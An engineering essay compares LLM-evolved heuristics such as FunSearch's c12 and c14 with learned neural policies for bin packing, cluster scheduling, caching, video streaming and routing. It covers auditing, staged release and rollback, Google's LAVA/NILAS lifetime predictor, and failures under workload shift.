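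The third step is therefore to predict decisions by hand in difficult cases. These should include values on either side of each threshold, extreme values such as a job that requests no CPU (which makes Google's Borg function divide by zero), and the same bins in a different order. Even for the simple replacement rule, this step exposes a mismatch between the written rule and the code. Suppose an item of 80 arrives when the list contains a bin with 90 free followed by an empty bin, with a = 1 and b = 21. The gaps would be 10 and 20, so neither bin qualifies under the rule's first two steps, and the written rule opens the new bin. The published code for ab-WorstFit gives both bins a score of −2, so a scheduler that takes the first of two equal scores will use the bin with 90 free. Only items of 79 or more, about one in 200, can trigger this, and the effect is tiny. But this code was written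 by hand to be clear, so a reviewer should expect similar mismatches in evolved code.

The fourth step, which explained c14, is to compare the evolved heuristic with a familiar rule decision by decision. The reviewer runs both rules on the same stream of items but places each item where the evolved heuristic chooses, so that both always face the same bins. Sorting the decisions on which they differ by a simple quantity, such as the gap that the familiar rule would have left, can reveal a threshold that the code does not show. The choice of familiar rule matters. For example, c14 would have differed from best fit so often that the pattern would have been hard to see.

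The reviewer should also try to replace the heuristic with something simpler. Pelleriti and colleagues tested a related idea on mathematical construction problems. They took programs from the middle of a search, kept their structure and used an automatic tuner to adjust the constants, with only 24 evaluations per program. This improved 22 of 36 programs. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole search, so the later part of those searches had added little that tuning could not. Scheduling may be different, but the test takes little enough compute to be worth trying.

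In another experiment, the prompts behind 36 improvements were each run ten times. The language model almost always produced a working program, but almost never the original one, and the new programs typically recovered about three-quarters of the original score. Much of what a reviewer finds strange in an evolved program may therefore be an accident of one run, so it is worth trying to remove.

If the simple version performs as well, engineers should release it and keep the evolved program as a reference. If it performs noticeably worse, the cases where the two versions differ show what the description missed. A heuristic that nobody can simplify or describe may still be worth releasing for its performance. But then its readability is not an advantage, and engineers should rely on the same limits and tests they would use for a neural network.

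### What an auditor can do with a learned policy

An auditor can do several of these steps without the code. In c12's problem, a network that scores each bin from the item's size and the bin's free space could receive only 7,371 different inputs, because all the sizes are whole numbers. The auditor could quickly calculate every score, plot the results and find thresholds such as 7 and 21 as easily as in the program. Hand-picked cases, comparison with worst fit and the search for a simpler substitute would also work as before. If there are too many possible inputs to calculate every score, the auditor can only sample them. But a network with a few input variables may still be easier to audit this way than c14, whose scores also depend on the order of the list.

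An auditor cannot read a neural network to spot possible problems, such as c14's dependence on neighbouring bins, before testing for them. Nor can an auditor delete a line from a network. The closest equivalent is to fix one input at a constant value and see whether the decisions change, which shows that the input matters but not how the network uses it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 result that certain questions about why a model reached a decision can be answered efficiently for decision trees, but not for networks with several layers.

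Kohler and colleagues turn a trained network into a program. Their method, INTERPRETER, builds a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. It records the network's decisions in a simulator and fits a first tree to them. It then runs the tree in the simulator and records the action the network would have taken in each situation the tree encounters. It adds these examples to the data and fits a new tree, which learns to handle the situations that the tree's own mistakes lead to. After ten rounds of 10,000 steps, INTERPRETER converts the best tree into Python if-else statements that a person can read and edit. A test may also compare two inputs, for example by subtracting a player's previous position from the current one. Without such tests, the trees did much worse on Atari video games.

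Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the original networks on six of eight Atari games and came close on the other two. They took 79 microseconds per decision, compared with 466 for the network. But they could not control two simulated robots, Walker2d and Hopper. A short program may be unable to reproduce a policy that has to coordinate many joints at once, just as short scoring functions fell behind networks on routing.

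A readable program extracted from a trained network can either explain the network or replace it. If the network stays in production, the program is a useful explanation only where the two make the same decisions. Equal scores do not guarantee this, because different policies can perform equally well, and the network may behave strangely in the rare cases that the program simplifies away. If engineers deploy the program instead, the code they read is the code that runs, and they should audit it like any other heuristic.

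### How well people predict what a policy will do

The case for readable code assumes that people can predict its decisions better than a network's, but researchers have rarely tested this. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an early paper on writing learned policies as programs, treats its programs as human-readable by construction and interpretability as hard to demonstrate by experiment. Guo and colleagues measured the interpretability of their lunar lander program by its line count and its cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through the code. c14 would score very well on both measures because it has few lines and no branches.

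Kohler and colleagues asked 19 participants which kind of policy seemed most interpretable, but this measures opinion rather than understanding. A reader may feel confident that they understand c12 and still wrongly expect it to choose the middle bin.

Other studies have directly tested whether people can predict what a policy will do, mostly with learned policies. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022), participants watched recordings of a trained agent moving through a small grid world, then guessed whether it would reach its goal from a new starting area. They were right 63% of the time after watching randomly chosen recordings and 69% after watching recordings selected to show how the agent behaves in unfamiliar situations. When asked to pick out the agent's actual behaviour in the new area, they were right 4% of the time with the random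 recordings and 36% with the selected ones. Each group had only 10 to 21 people, so the differences between kinds of recording are uncertain, but even with the selected recordings, about a third of the guesses about success were wrong.

*Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) gave people something closer to code, short logical rules extracted from neural policies. The study asked 144 questions that required participants to choose between two angles using the rules. In every condition, accuracy was above the 50% expected from guessing. The paper calls the study minimal and recommends a more rigorous one.

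Three more studies offer useful designs. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) showed people a summary of an agent's decisions and asked what it would do in situations that the summary left out. In a task about choosing HIV treatments, the researchers disguised the disease and drug names so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), participants watched a one-minute video of a simulated car and then predicted its next moves. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) asked 25 people to predict a person's next five actions from the previous twenty, and used the same method to test predictions about agents that follow simple scripts. Participants watched the scripted agents without reading their scripts, so the study does not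 measure the benefit of having the code.

None of these studies compares how well people predict readable code and a neural policy on the same task. The 2023 paper on MicroRTS programs reported that nobody had systematically evaluated how interpretable such programs are, and there still seems to be no direct comparison. Claims that evolved code is more predictable than a network therefore rest on the intuition that short code is easy to follow, which is true of c12 but not of c14.

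Before a release, a team can test whether its engineers can predict the heuristic's choices. Two or three engineers who did not work on the search read the code, with comments removed and variables renamed, and then answer 30 questions about which of two machines it will choose. The questions should come from cases where the heuristic disagrees with best fit. Someone who guesses will get 15 right on average, and 20 or more only about one time in twenty. If a learned policy is also a candidate, another group can answer the same kind of questions about it after studying a few dozen of its past decisions. A heuristic with low scores may still be good, but the team could not count on its engineers to predict what it will do during an incident.

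## Testing and releasing a heuristic or a learned model

An audit covers only the cases that reviewers think to check, and live systems always contain others, so companies usually release a new decision procedure in steps. Engineers replay recent workloads not used in its design through the new version, run it alongside the old one without applying its decisions, try it on a small part of the system and then extend it, with a tested way to return to the old version. The steps are the same for an evolved heuristic and a learned model, but some of the work differs. Google lists ease of deployment among the advantages of its evolved Borg heuristic, yet Borg also runs a learned model that goes through the same release process as the rest of the scheduler's code.

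### Review and replay

When someone changes a heuristic, the reviewer gets a diff, a list of the changed lines. The reviewer can see that a threshold has moved from 21 to 24 and ask why. Retraining a neural network usually changes every weight, so a reviewer can't learn anything from a diff of the weights. The ride-hailing company Uber runs thousands of models and retrains many of them daily or weekly. According to Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*, each training run produces a standard report with data-quality measures, a ranking of the most influential inputs and the results of offline tests. The report shows how well the new model performs overall, but not which decisions will change.

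The model's inputs also need checking. Uber insists that the code for filling in missing values be identical in training and in live use. If the training code replaces a missing memory request with the average but the live system replaces it with zero, the model will make predictions from inputs that no longer mean what they did in training. An evolved heuristic can go wrong in the same way if the evaluator and the live system calculate an input differently, but Google's Borg function has only four inputs to compare.

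A heuristic adds no new dependencies, because engineers build it with the surrounding program. A model may need a file of weights and a library to run it, and rebuilding the model exactly also requires the original training data and settings. Saving the weights is enough to run an old model again, but not to correct it. Repeating an evolutionary search wouldn't reproduce the same program, but engineers rarely need to repeat it because they can edit the code.

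In a replay, engineers run the old and new versions on the same recorded workload and compare the results. The recording should be more recent than the data used to search for the heuristic or train the model. Google did this when it tested its Borg heuristic. Engineers should also measure how long each decision takes. A short formula will almost always be fast enough, but a model may need a strict time limit.

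### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new version receives live inputs and logs its answers while the old version still makes the decisions. Uber does this for more than 75% of its critical live uses of machine learning. Shadow running tests a learned predictor's accuracy almost completely, because the right answer is known once the job ends.

Shadow running is less informative for a heuristic or learned policy that chooses machines. Suppose the new version would put a job on machine B, but the old version puts it on machine A. When the next job arrives, the new version has to choose between a fuller A and an emptier B than its own decision would have left. You therefore can't tell from its log how tightly it would have packed the machines over a week. You can measure that in a simulator, which applies the new version's decisions.

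The log can still show crashes, invalid scores, slow calculations and how often the two versions disagree. For example, it would show whether any live job requests zero CPU, which would make Google's published function divide by zero.

### The trial, the rollout and the way back

Uber first sends a small share of live traffic to a new model and automatically rolls back to the last good version if error rates, response times or processor use exceed set limits. These checks catch a broken release but may miss a heuristic that packs badly, because a badly packed data centre can run for some time without errors, so engineers also need to watch a measure such as stranded resources.

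Restoring the old version does not undo what the new version has already done. Google's cloud runs virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical machine. Those that run for more than 30 days use 18% of the computing resources, according to *Solving virtual machine puzzles* (Worah and Maas, 2025). Unless Google moved them, virtual machines placed by a bad release could stay where they were for weeks after the old code returned, whether the release contained a formula or a network.

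Model data becomes riskier than code when a company releases it by a faster route. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, uses a learned model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or a bot. Its machines read a file listing the model's inputs, known as features. Cloudflare (2025) reports that it generated this file every five minutes and sent it to its entire network so that it could respond quickly to new kinds of attack. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions caused an outage by filling the file with duplicates and pushing it over a limit of 200 features. The model normally used about 60. The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software did not handle the error and failed. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked likely bots also blocked real visitors.

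This outage came from faults in a data file and in the ordinary code that read it, not from the model's predictions. An evolved heuristic that loads its constants from a file sent to every machine would run the same risk. Rollback was also slow. The first errors appeared at 11:28, engineers began to focus on restoring an earlier file at 13:37, and the correct file reached the whole network at 14:30. Cloudflare later decided to release configuration changes in controlled stages, as it already did with software. It has since finished the work that it believes would have prevented this outage and another in December 2025.

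A simple safeguard for a scheduler is to keep the old scoring function in the new release, with a switch that selects it. Engineers should try the switch during the trial, when a mistake affects only a few machines.

### Google's lifetime predictor

*LAVA* (Ling, Worah et al., 2024) describes the learned model that Google put inside Borg to predict how long virtual machines will run. In the paper's data, 88% of virtual machines last less than an hour, but those that last longer account for 98% of the resources used. A physical machine becomes empty only when its last virtual machine ends. Google needs empty machines for security updates and for virtual machines that fill most or all of a physical machine. It can also switch empty machines to a low-power mode.

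Microsoft had already used lifetime predictions for this purpose, but its method predicted each virtual machine's lifetime only once, at the start, so small errors could add up. If 1% of the virtual machines predicted to be short-lived are actually long-lived, a physical machine hosting 70 of them has a just over 50% chance (1 − 0.99⁷⁰) of hosting at least one that is long-lived. That one mistake can keep the physical machine occupied for months. According to Ling and colleagues, Microsoft deployed a version that gained less but tolerated errors better.

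Google's solution is to update its prediction of a virtual machine's lifetime as the machine runs. Suppose that of ten virtual machines with the same characteristics, nine run for 1 hour and one runs for 100. Their average lifetime is 10.9 hours, which is wrong for all of them. But if one is still running after 2 hours, it must be the long one, and it has 98 hours left. The full distribution of lifetimes is therefore more useful than the average. In one distribution from Google's data, a virtual machine's expected lifetime is 0.2 days when it starts. After it has run for a day, its expected remaining lifetime is 4 days, and after a week, 10 days.

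The model is a sequence of 2,000 gradient-boosted decision trees with up to 32 nodes each, in which each new tree corrects the combined errors of the earlier ones. The trees predict a single number rather than a distribution, so Ling and colleagues added the time the virtual machine has already run as an input. They also turned each training record into several examples. The record of a virtual machine that lasted 8 hours becomes one example with 1 hour run and 7 remaining, another with 2 hours run and 6 remaining, and so on. The other eight inputs include the machine's location, size and priority.

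Of the virtual machines the model predicts will last more than seven days, 99% do, and it finds 70% of all machines that last that long. A neural network was equally precise but found only 58%.

Google required a model that people could interpret and explain. The team started with a lookup table of survival curves, which was easy to explain but much less accurate, and then chose a model with 2,000 trees as the best combination of accuracy and explainability. Being explainable in this sense is a weaker standard than being predictable by hand. Engineers can see which inputs influence the model most, but they have to run it to get any single prediction.

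### How Borg uses the predictions

Google developed three algorithms that use the predictions. The one in production is NILAS (Non-Invasive Lifetime Aware Scheduling), which prefers a physical machine that the new virtual machine would keep occupied for little or no extra time. Suppose the new virtual machine should last 6 hours and 10 minutes. If machine A should be empty in 5 hours, placing it there would delay that by 70 minutes. If machine B already has a virtual machine that should run for another 8 hours, placing it there would cause no delay. NILAS converts each delay into a score on a short scale, in this case 2 for A and 0 for B, and prefers the lower score. It uses fresh predictions for the virtual machines already on A and B, so a wrong prediction made when one of them started doesn't keep affecting later placements.

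Borg compares physical machines by one criterion at a time and moves on to the next only to break ties. The lifetime cost is near the end of the list, just above the packing score, so a wrong prediction can't override a more important business goal. The lifetime cost has only a few possible values, so enough machines tie for the packing score to matter.

This order may also mean that the extreme scores Google's evolved function gives to jobs with tiny CPU requests do not matter. If Borg uses the function as one of these successive criteria, the scores affect only the ranking of the machines, so their size is irrelevant. However, Ling and colleagues describe only the scheduling of virtual machines, so Borg may treat the evolved score differently.

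The second algorithm, called LAVA (Lifetime-Aware VM Allocation) like the whole project, fills gaps on a long-occupied machine with virtual machines that should last at most a tenth as long. Even if one of them runs several times longer than predicted, it will probably end before the longer-lived ones. If a physical machine is still occupied after its expected time, LAVA moves it to a longer lifetime class. When Google has to clear a physical machine, for example for maintenance, the third algorithm, LARS (Lifetime-Aware ReScheduling), moves the virtual machines with the longest remaining lifetimes first, so that some of the others end before they have to move.

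Only simulations support the gains from LAVA and LARS. In tests on 24 groups of machines, NILAS increased the share of empty machines by 6.1 percentage points, LAVA by 6.5 and the Microsoft method by 5.0. LARS reduced moves by about 4.5%, but that simulation used true lifetimes instead of predictions, so the reduction in practice would probably be smaller.

### Compiling the model into the scheduler

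Microsoft runs its lifetime model on separate servers and stores earlier predictions in case the servers are unavailable. Google also considered separate servers, but they would have run on Borg, so the scheduler would have depended on servers that it had to schedule. Their failure could also have spread to Borg.

Google instead compiled the model into the scheduler's binary, the executable file that engineers install. The model adds less than 10 megabytes to the binary. Its median prediction time is 9 microseconds, 780 times less than with Microsoft's separate servers, which works out to about 7 milliseconds for Microsoft. The difference matters because NILAS predicts often. Google's model can make 100 predictions in about a millisecond, while 100 consecutive server calls would take 0.7 seconds. In Google's largest zones, even the fast version became a bottleneck, so Borg now stores each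 physical machine's expected exit time and updates it when a virtual machine arrives or leaves, when the expected time passes or after a set interval.

Compiling the model into Borg also solved a release problem. Ling and colleagues worried that a separately released model would bypass Borg's existing checks and become a single point of failure. Now each new version of the model ships with a new version of Borg, starting with a canary, a small first deployment that engineers watch for trouble. They test the scheduler and the model together, and an earlier binary contains its matching model. The team also recorded how much time, memory and processor capacity the model used, and how often the lifetime cost broke a tie. In an early deployment, this monitoring exposed a bug in how Borg called the model.

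Ease of deployment therefore depends partly on engineering, and a small compiled model can follow the same release process as code. LLVM's inlining network is also built into the program that uses it. But an engineer who finds a bad prediction still cannot edit one of the 2,000 trees and be confident about how other predictions will change. The only safe repairs are to retrain the model or write an exception in the surrounding code.

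The NILAS team started in 2020 and soon had models and algorithms working in simulation, but NILAS only entered production in early 2024. Most of that time went into making it ready for production. Google's evolved function replaced an existing function with the same role, so it needed much less new machinery. A second compiled model should be quicker to release because the route to production now exists, but a model of several gigabytes would be harder to fit into a scheduler.

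### What the trials found

Google built its simulator for NILAS from the scheduler's production code and checked it against real data centres. It then tested NILAS in waves on two families of virtual machines, C2 and E2.

| Trial | Comparison | Increase in empty machines (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| C2, first wave | Half of the machines against the other half | 2.3 |
| C2, second wave, first group | Half against half | 2.7 |
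| C2, second wave, second group | Half against half | 9.2 |
| C2, third wave | Whole group against a forecast | 4.9 (0.54 to 9.2) |
| E2, first wave | Whole group against a forecast | 6.1 (1.9 to 10.0) |

Splitting a group in half gives a cleaner comparison, because both halves are subject to the same changes in demand. But Google's measure of stranded resources works only for a whole group, so in the last two trials the team applied NILAS to every machine and compared the result with a statistical forecast of what would have happened without it. The ranges in brackets show how uncertain that forecast is. In the third C2 wave, stranded CPU fell by about 3% and stranded memory by about 2%, again with wide ranges.

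The often-quoted gain of 2.3 to 9.2 points is the range across the pilots. After the fleet-wide rollout for one family of virtual machines, the increase was 4 points. One point is typically worth about 1% of a cluster's capacity, but this gain is not directly comparable with the 0.7% from the evolved heuristic, because they measure different things on different parts of Google's fleet.

### Facebook's simplified video policy

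A company can also make a learned policy easier to release by replacing it with something simpler after training. Facebook did this with its web video player several years before AlphaEvolve. The player downloads a video in pieces of a few seconds each and chooses a bitrate (the amount of data per second) for each piece. A higher bitrate gives a better picture, but if the connection is too slow for it, the player runs out of video and stalls.

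Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network in a simulator on more than 100,000 recorded viewing sessions. Like a scheduling heuristic, the network scored each available version of the next piece of video, using the predicted connection speed, the amount of video already downloaded and the file size. The policy had to run in the viewer's browser because asking a server for each decision would have added delay.

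When they plotted the network's choices, Mao and colleagues found that the boundaries between bitrates were almost straight lines. They therefore recorded its average choice for many random combinations of speed and downloaded video, and fitted a formula with three constants:

intended bitrate = a × predicted speed + b × downloaded video + c

The player picks the highest available bitrate below the formula's result. With made-up constants of 0.8, 0.1 and −0.2, a predicted speed of 3 megabits per second and 10 seconds of downloaded video, the result is 0.8 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 − 0.2 = 3.2. If the video is available at 1, 2.5 and 4 megabits per second, the player picks 2.5.

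Facebook tested this formula against its existing handwritten rule for a week, in more than 30 million sessions. Average bitrate rose by 1.6% and the stall rate fell by 0.4%. On connections slower than 500 kilobits per second, the improvements were 5.9% and 2.4%. The live test did not include the original network, so the effect of simplifying it is known only from simulation. In simulation, the formula's stall rate was 0.8% worse than the network's on average, but 8.9% worse at the 95th percentile, among the sessions with the most stalls. Simplifying the network gave Facebook a rule that engineers could check, but it mainly hurt viewers who already had the worst connections.

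Facebook still needed the network to find the formula. When Mao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a linear policy directly, it did not beat the handwritten rule. But they conceded that a general-purpose tuner is currently more practical than reinforcement learning for such a simple rule. Google's Vizier, for example, tuned the constants in Magellan's evolved code. Mao and colleagues also expected that a policy with more inputs, such as the viewer's region or the content of the video, would probably have to remain a network.

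### Readable rules that choose among networks

*ReForge* (He and Liu, 2026), a more recent system for video streaming, keeps the neural networks and makes only the choice among policies readable. A few if-then rules decide which of five existing policies, three of them neural networks, picks the next bitrate. When viewers begin to use a new kind of connection, such as 5G, a language model reads how each policy performs on it and rewrites the rules. The language model does not run during playback.

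The system releases new rules only if they pass a replay on every kind of connection served so far. The replay is graded with a quality score that rises with bitrate and falls with stalls and sudden changes. The average score must rise by at least 0.01, and no kind of connection may fall more than 0.01 below its best previous result. Random variation between runs is about 0.026, enough to hide changes this small, so He and Liu test the old and new rules on identical simulated sessions with identical delays, which cancels out most of the variation. A fast simulator runs 8,192 sessions in about half a second instead of 220 seconds, making it practical to test every revision.

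Across nine sets of recorded connections, the revisions raised the average score from 1.43 to 1.79, compared with 1.66 for the best single policy. An evolutionary search without a language model reached 1.77 under the same test, so the language model contributed little. He and Liu also trained a small network to choose among the five policies and retrained it for each new kind of connection. When they released the network without the test, its average on the original five sets fell to 1.44, compared with 1.58 for the readable rules. When they applied the test, its overall average was 1.50. They list it among the methods that were not revised, which suggests that no retrained version passed. Retraining changed the network's choices everywhere, whereas a new rule can leave the others unchanged.

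This is an advantage of readable rules at release, although the evidence comes from simulation and a test in a real video player, not from millions of viewers. The rules are only one layer of the system. They show which policy chose a bitrate, but when that policy is a network, they don't show why it made that choice. The player also has to run three networks that Facebook's formula didn't need.

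## How heuristics and learned policies fail under workload shift

Replaying recent jobs shows how a new heuristic or model handles a company's existing work. A harder test is a workload shift, when the inputs differ from those engineers used to design or train the system, such as when a new service sends thousands of small jobs. Google lists predictability among the advantages of evolved code. FunSearch's programs are a good test of that claim because anyone can read them and other researchers have run them on thousands of packing problems outside their design range.

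### FunSearch's programs on other packing problems

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested ten packing heuristics on 6,064 problems from 12 datasets. Five were classical rules, including best fit, first fit and worst fit, and the other five, including c12 and c14, came from searches with language models. Bin capacities ranged from 50 to 1.5 million, and the number of items from 27 to a million. Sim and colleagues left out two standard datasets whose items followed the same distribution as the problems used in the searches.

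They used three metrics. Average excess bins is the percentage of bins used beyond a lower bound, which is the total item size divided by bin capacity. Falkenauer's fitness raises each bin's filled share to a power and takes the average, which favours full bins over evenly filled ones. With a power of 2, for example, one full and one half-full bin score 0.625, while two bins that are three-quarters full score 0.5625. The third metric is the share of problems on which no other heuristic used fewer bins.

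Best fit came first overall, with an average excess of 5.85% over the lower bound, and led on ten of the 12 datasets. c12 came second. c14 easily beats best fit on the Weibull problems it was evolved for, but here it had the highest excess on every dataset. It averaged 113.21%, more than twice as many bins as the lower bound, and matched the best result on only one of 6,064 problems.

c12's second place is less impressive than it looks. Its thresholds, 7 and 21, are fixed numbers for bins that hold 150 units. In nine of the 12 datasets a bin holds 1,000 units or more, so gaps of 21 or less are uncommon. Every other bin gets the same score, and c12 takes the first one in the list, which is first fit. An engineer who switched the job records from gigabytes to megabytes would disable c12's strategy in the same way.

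c14's failure can be reproduced by hand. Suppose every item is 20 units and a bin holds 100. After the first item, its bin has 80 units free. c14's formula gives that bin 36.8 and an empty bin 26.25. The program then reverses the signs and subtracts the previous bin's value from each bin's value. The first empty bin after the used one gets −26.25 + 36.8 = 10.55, the highest score in the list, so the second item goes into a new bin. The same thing happens to every later item, and c14 ends up with one item per bin when five would fit. Fewer than one item in ten was this small in the problems that guided the search, and such items never arrived in long unbroken runs.

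Smaller workload changes also hurt performance. c12 already loses to best fit on short streams of items, and Herrmann and Pallez found that c14 does even worse on them. On a second Weibull distribution, with item sizes clustered around 70 instead of 40, c14 performed too poorly to appear on their chart.

Newer search methods have the same weakness. In *RAISE*, Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026) ran several of them on five Weibull problems and tested the resulting programs on five other distributions. The table gives the excess over the lower bound for 5,000 items and bins of capacity 200. ReEvo is a search in which the language model also writes reflections on earlier programs.

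| Item sizes | Best fit | EoH | ReEvo | RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.72% | 5.18% | 5.47% | 1.95% |
| Normal | 2.80% | 6.31% | 6.54% | 2.91% |
| Lognormal | 1.91% | 1.32% | 0.71% | 1.25% |
| Exponential | 0.30% | 5.30% | 3.01% | 0.31% |
| Triangular | 3.01% | 5.77% | 3.22% | 1.92% |
| Average | 1.95% | 4.78% | 3.79% | 1.67% |

RAISE adds a second loop to the search. Every five generations, an ordinary optimiser that does not call the language model looks for item sizes, within a set distance of the originals, on which the current best program wastes the most space. Later programs must handle those sizes too. Of the four distances that Liu, Figalli and colleagues tried, only the one in the table gave results that clearly beat best fit on average. They compared the four on the shifted problems, whereas an engineer would have to choose the distance before knowing what the shift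 will be. Their headline figure, that existing methods get up to 19 times worse under shift, appears to compare EoH's 5.30% on exponential sizes with 0.27% for one version of RAISE. It does not compare the same program before and after a shift.

Evolved code sometimes holds up when the workload shifts. In the same experiments, evolved rules for factory scheduling still produced schedules that finished about 9% earlier than those from the best handwritten rule after the distribution of job times changed. Siboni and colleagues tested their 174 steel-rolling programs in 42 situations outside the range of the search. Programs that ranked high inside the range usually ranked high outside it. The single best program was brittle, but portfolios of several programs held up. Five runs stopped with an error at one extreme setting, and Siboni and colleagues excluded them from the results, though they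 would have counted as failures in a steel mill.

### A guarantee for the two-number rule

Herrmann and Pallez's replacement rule also loses its advantage if the item sizes change and nobody retunes its two numbers, a and b. They write that it can then need up to c/(c − b) times the optimal number of bins, where c is the capacity. With a capacity of 100 and b = 21, that is 100/79, or about 1.27. When the items are tiny, the rule opens a new bin once the next item would leave 21 units or less in the current one, so each bin ends up about 79% full.

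This argument covers only tiny items, and the rule can perform worse on larger ones. Suppose every item is 40 units and a = 1. A second item in the same bin would leave a gap of 20, which the rule does not allow. It therefore puts one item in each bin when two would fit. This uses twice the optimal number of bins, so the 1.27 found in one bad case is not an upper bound.

A true limit does follow from the rule, however. The rule opens a new bin only when, for every used bin, the item either doesn't fit or would leave a gap of 21 units or less. Either way, the item and the contents of any used bin total at least 79 units. The item goes into the new bin, and bins never lose items in textbook packing, so any two bins together always hold at least 79 units. N bins therefore hold at least 79 × (N − 1)/2 units in total. The best possible packing needs at least one bin per 100 units, so N is at most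 2.53 times the optimum, plus one bin. The same argument gives a factor of 2 for best fit, where any two bins together hold more than 100 units.

c14 has no such limit, since it used five times the optimum on items of 20 units. But the proof depends only on when the rule opens a new bin. Trusted code could hide the empty bins from any scoring function whenever a used bin would keep more than 21 units free, and the limit of 2.53 would then hold for c14 or a neural network as well. Reading the simple rule makes the limit easy to find, but the restriction is what enforces it. The proof also assumes that items stay where they are. In a data centre jobs end, and a scheduler can be left with many nearly empty machines whatever rule it followed.

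### Learned policies on unfamiliar inputs

Cache eviction policies can be compared broadly because companies have recorded thousands of workloads. *Learning-Augmented Heuristics* (Xia, Nixon and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on 1,035 production recordings and looked at each policy's worst result relative to FIFO. In these tests, whether a policy was learned did not predict how badly it could fail. LRB, a learned policy that predicts when each item will next be requested, and LIRS, a handwritten heuristic, stood out for raising misses by between 20% and 72%. 3L-Cache, a newer learned policy, raised misses by 8.8%, and 2Q, an old handwritten one, raised them by 4.3%.

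Xia and colleagues attribute the failures of learned policies partly to their training objective. LRB is trained to reduce its error in predicting the next request, but a model with a smaller average error can still evict the wrong item. Their own design, S4-FIFO, uses a simple heuristic to decide evictions. A small model of 20 decision trees uses the first fifth of a recording to pick one of 18 settings for the heuristic. The settings were chosen for good results, and the model's training penalised those that did worse than FIFO. On its worst recording, S4-FIFO had 0.8% more misses than FIFO. With large caches, its average improvement over FIFO was 8% greater than 3L-Cache's.

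The recordings in this test came from the same 14 sources as the training data, so most were new examples of familiar kinds of workload. Xia and colleagues also trained a model only on data from a content delivery network and found that it still worked on Twitter's caches.

In routing, the network lost more of its advantage than the evolved code when the problems changed. The figures below are from Chen, Qin and colleagues, who moved their code from random 50-stop problems to standard benchmark collections. Each percentage is how much longer the routes were than those from a strong conventional solver or reference solution.

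| Problems | Evolved code | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tours, 50 random stops | 13.8% | 0.5% |
| Tours, standard collection | 20.2% | 7.3% |
| Deliveries, 50 random customers | 23.3% | 4.5% |
| Deliveries, standard collection | 14.5% | 17.5% |

On deliveries, the network's excess rose by 13 points, while the heuristic's fell by almost 9. On tours, both got worse by a similar amount, and the network stayed well ahead. A network that degrades more than a heuristic under workload shift can still be the better choice if its initial lead was large enough.

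In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) reran some of the comparisons behind earlier claims that programs cope with unfamiliar situations better than networks do, and found that the networks had been at an unfair disadvantage. In a car-racing simulator, the original networks drove faster than the program on the training track but crashed on new ones. When Rajabpour and colleagues halved the reward for speed, the new networks were slower than the program on the training track, but about 70 to 75% of those that had learned one track could also finish two unseen ones. However, only 13 of 30 training attempts produced a network that could complete the training track.

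In a second test, a simulated robot moved from a small grid to one of 100 by 100 squares. A network that saw the whole grid scored almost nothing on the large one. A simpler network received only a few facts about its surroundings, as the program did, plus its own last action. It scored perfectly on four of five tasks, and the program did so on two. Few inputs and a cautious objective therefore explain much of the robustness that people credited to programs. Evolved heuristics usually have few inputs by default, which is an advantage, but an engineer can give a network the same inputs.

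### The course of an incident

If readable code fails as readily as a network, its value has to come from what happens after the failure. Suppose a team uses c12 to pack jobs onto machines of 150 units, and a new service starts sending only jobs of 15 units. Once a machine has 30 units free, adding another job would leave a gap of 15. c12 avoids gaps of that size, a rule that suited its original jobs, so it starts a new machine. Each machine gets eight jobs instead of the ten that would fit, and the team needs 25% more machines.

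Engineers would detect a failure in much the same way for c12 as for a learned policy. Neither produces an error, so the first sign is a rising number of machines for the same amount of work. The team could have set an alarm for jobs outside the range of 20 to 100, and the same alarm would work for a network trained on that range. For a cache, engineers can also measure the hit rate another rule would have achieved. *WAKMan* (2026) does this inside vLLM, a program that serves language models. Every few minutes, it replays the identifiers of recent requests through simulated versions of two eviction rules, LRU and S3-FIFO, and compares their hit rates. The method needs no graphics processor and works regardless of who or what wrote the rules.

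Readable code helps most in finding the cause. The log shows hundreds of machines stuck at 30 units free, and an engineer can see why within seconds from c12's list of scores, where a gap of 15 scores 0.97 and an empty machine scores 0.99. Engineers could find the same pattern in a network with only two inputs by calculating every score. With dozens of inputs, they would have to compare the new jobs with the training data, replay them with one input changed at a time and guess which difference mattered. Xia and colleagues consider learned eviction risky at scale partly because operators cannot explain a learned score when misses rise.

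Engineers can also search for the cause of an incident before it happens. Microsoft routes traffic between data centres with a readable heuristic that sends small demands along their shortest paths and then finds the best routes for the rest. If ten small demands fill a link that one large demand needs, the large one gets less capacity, even if the small ones had other routes available. *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that such skewed demands can reduce performance by 30%, and reports that Microsoft deployed the heuristic because these demands are uncommon.

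Tools called heuristic analysers can find such cases automatically by searching a mathematical model of the heuristic for the inputs on which it falls furthest behind the best solution. Karimi and colleagues gave these inputs and explanations of the failures to a language model that was rewriting the heuristic. They report a worst case about 28 times better than FunSearch's, though this was for one traffic problem. On a larger network, the worst shortfall fell from 46% with the original rule to 27% with the new one. Somebody still has to write the mathematical model, which language models could not do unaided, and the analysers are slow. A short rule is easier to translate into such a model than one with hundreds of lines.

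The emergency fix for c12 is to set the scores for gaps of 8 to 21 to 0.99. This makes machines with those gaps eligible and changes nothing for tighter fits. Jobs of 15 units then fill each machine completely, but c12 loses some of its 2% advantage on ordinary jobs. A network can't be edited this way, so its owners would have to retrain it on the new jobs and release it again. In the meantime, they could add an exception to the surrounding code that sends jobs below 20 units to best fit.

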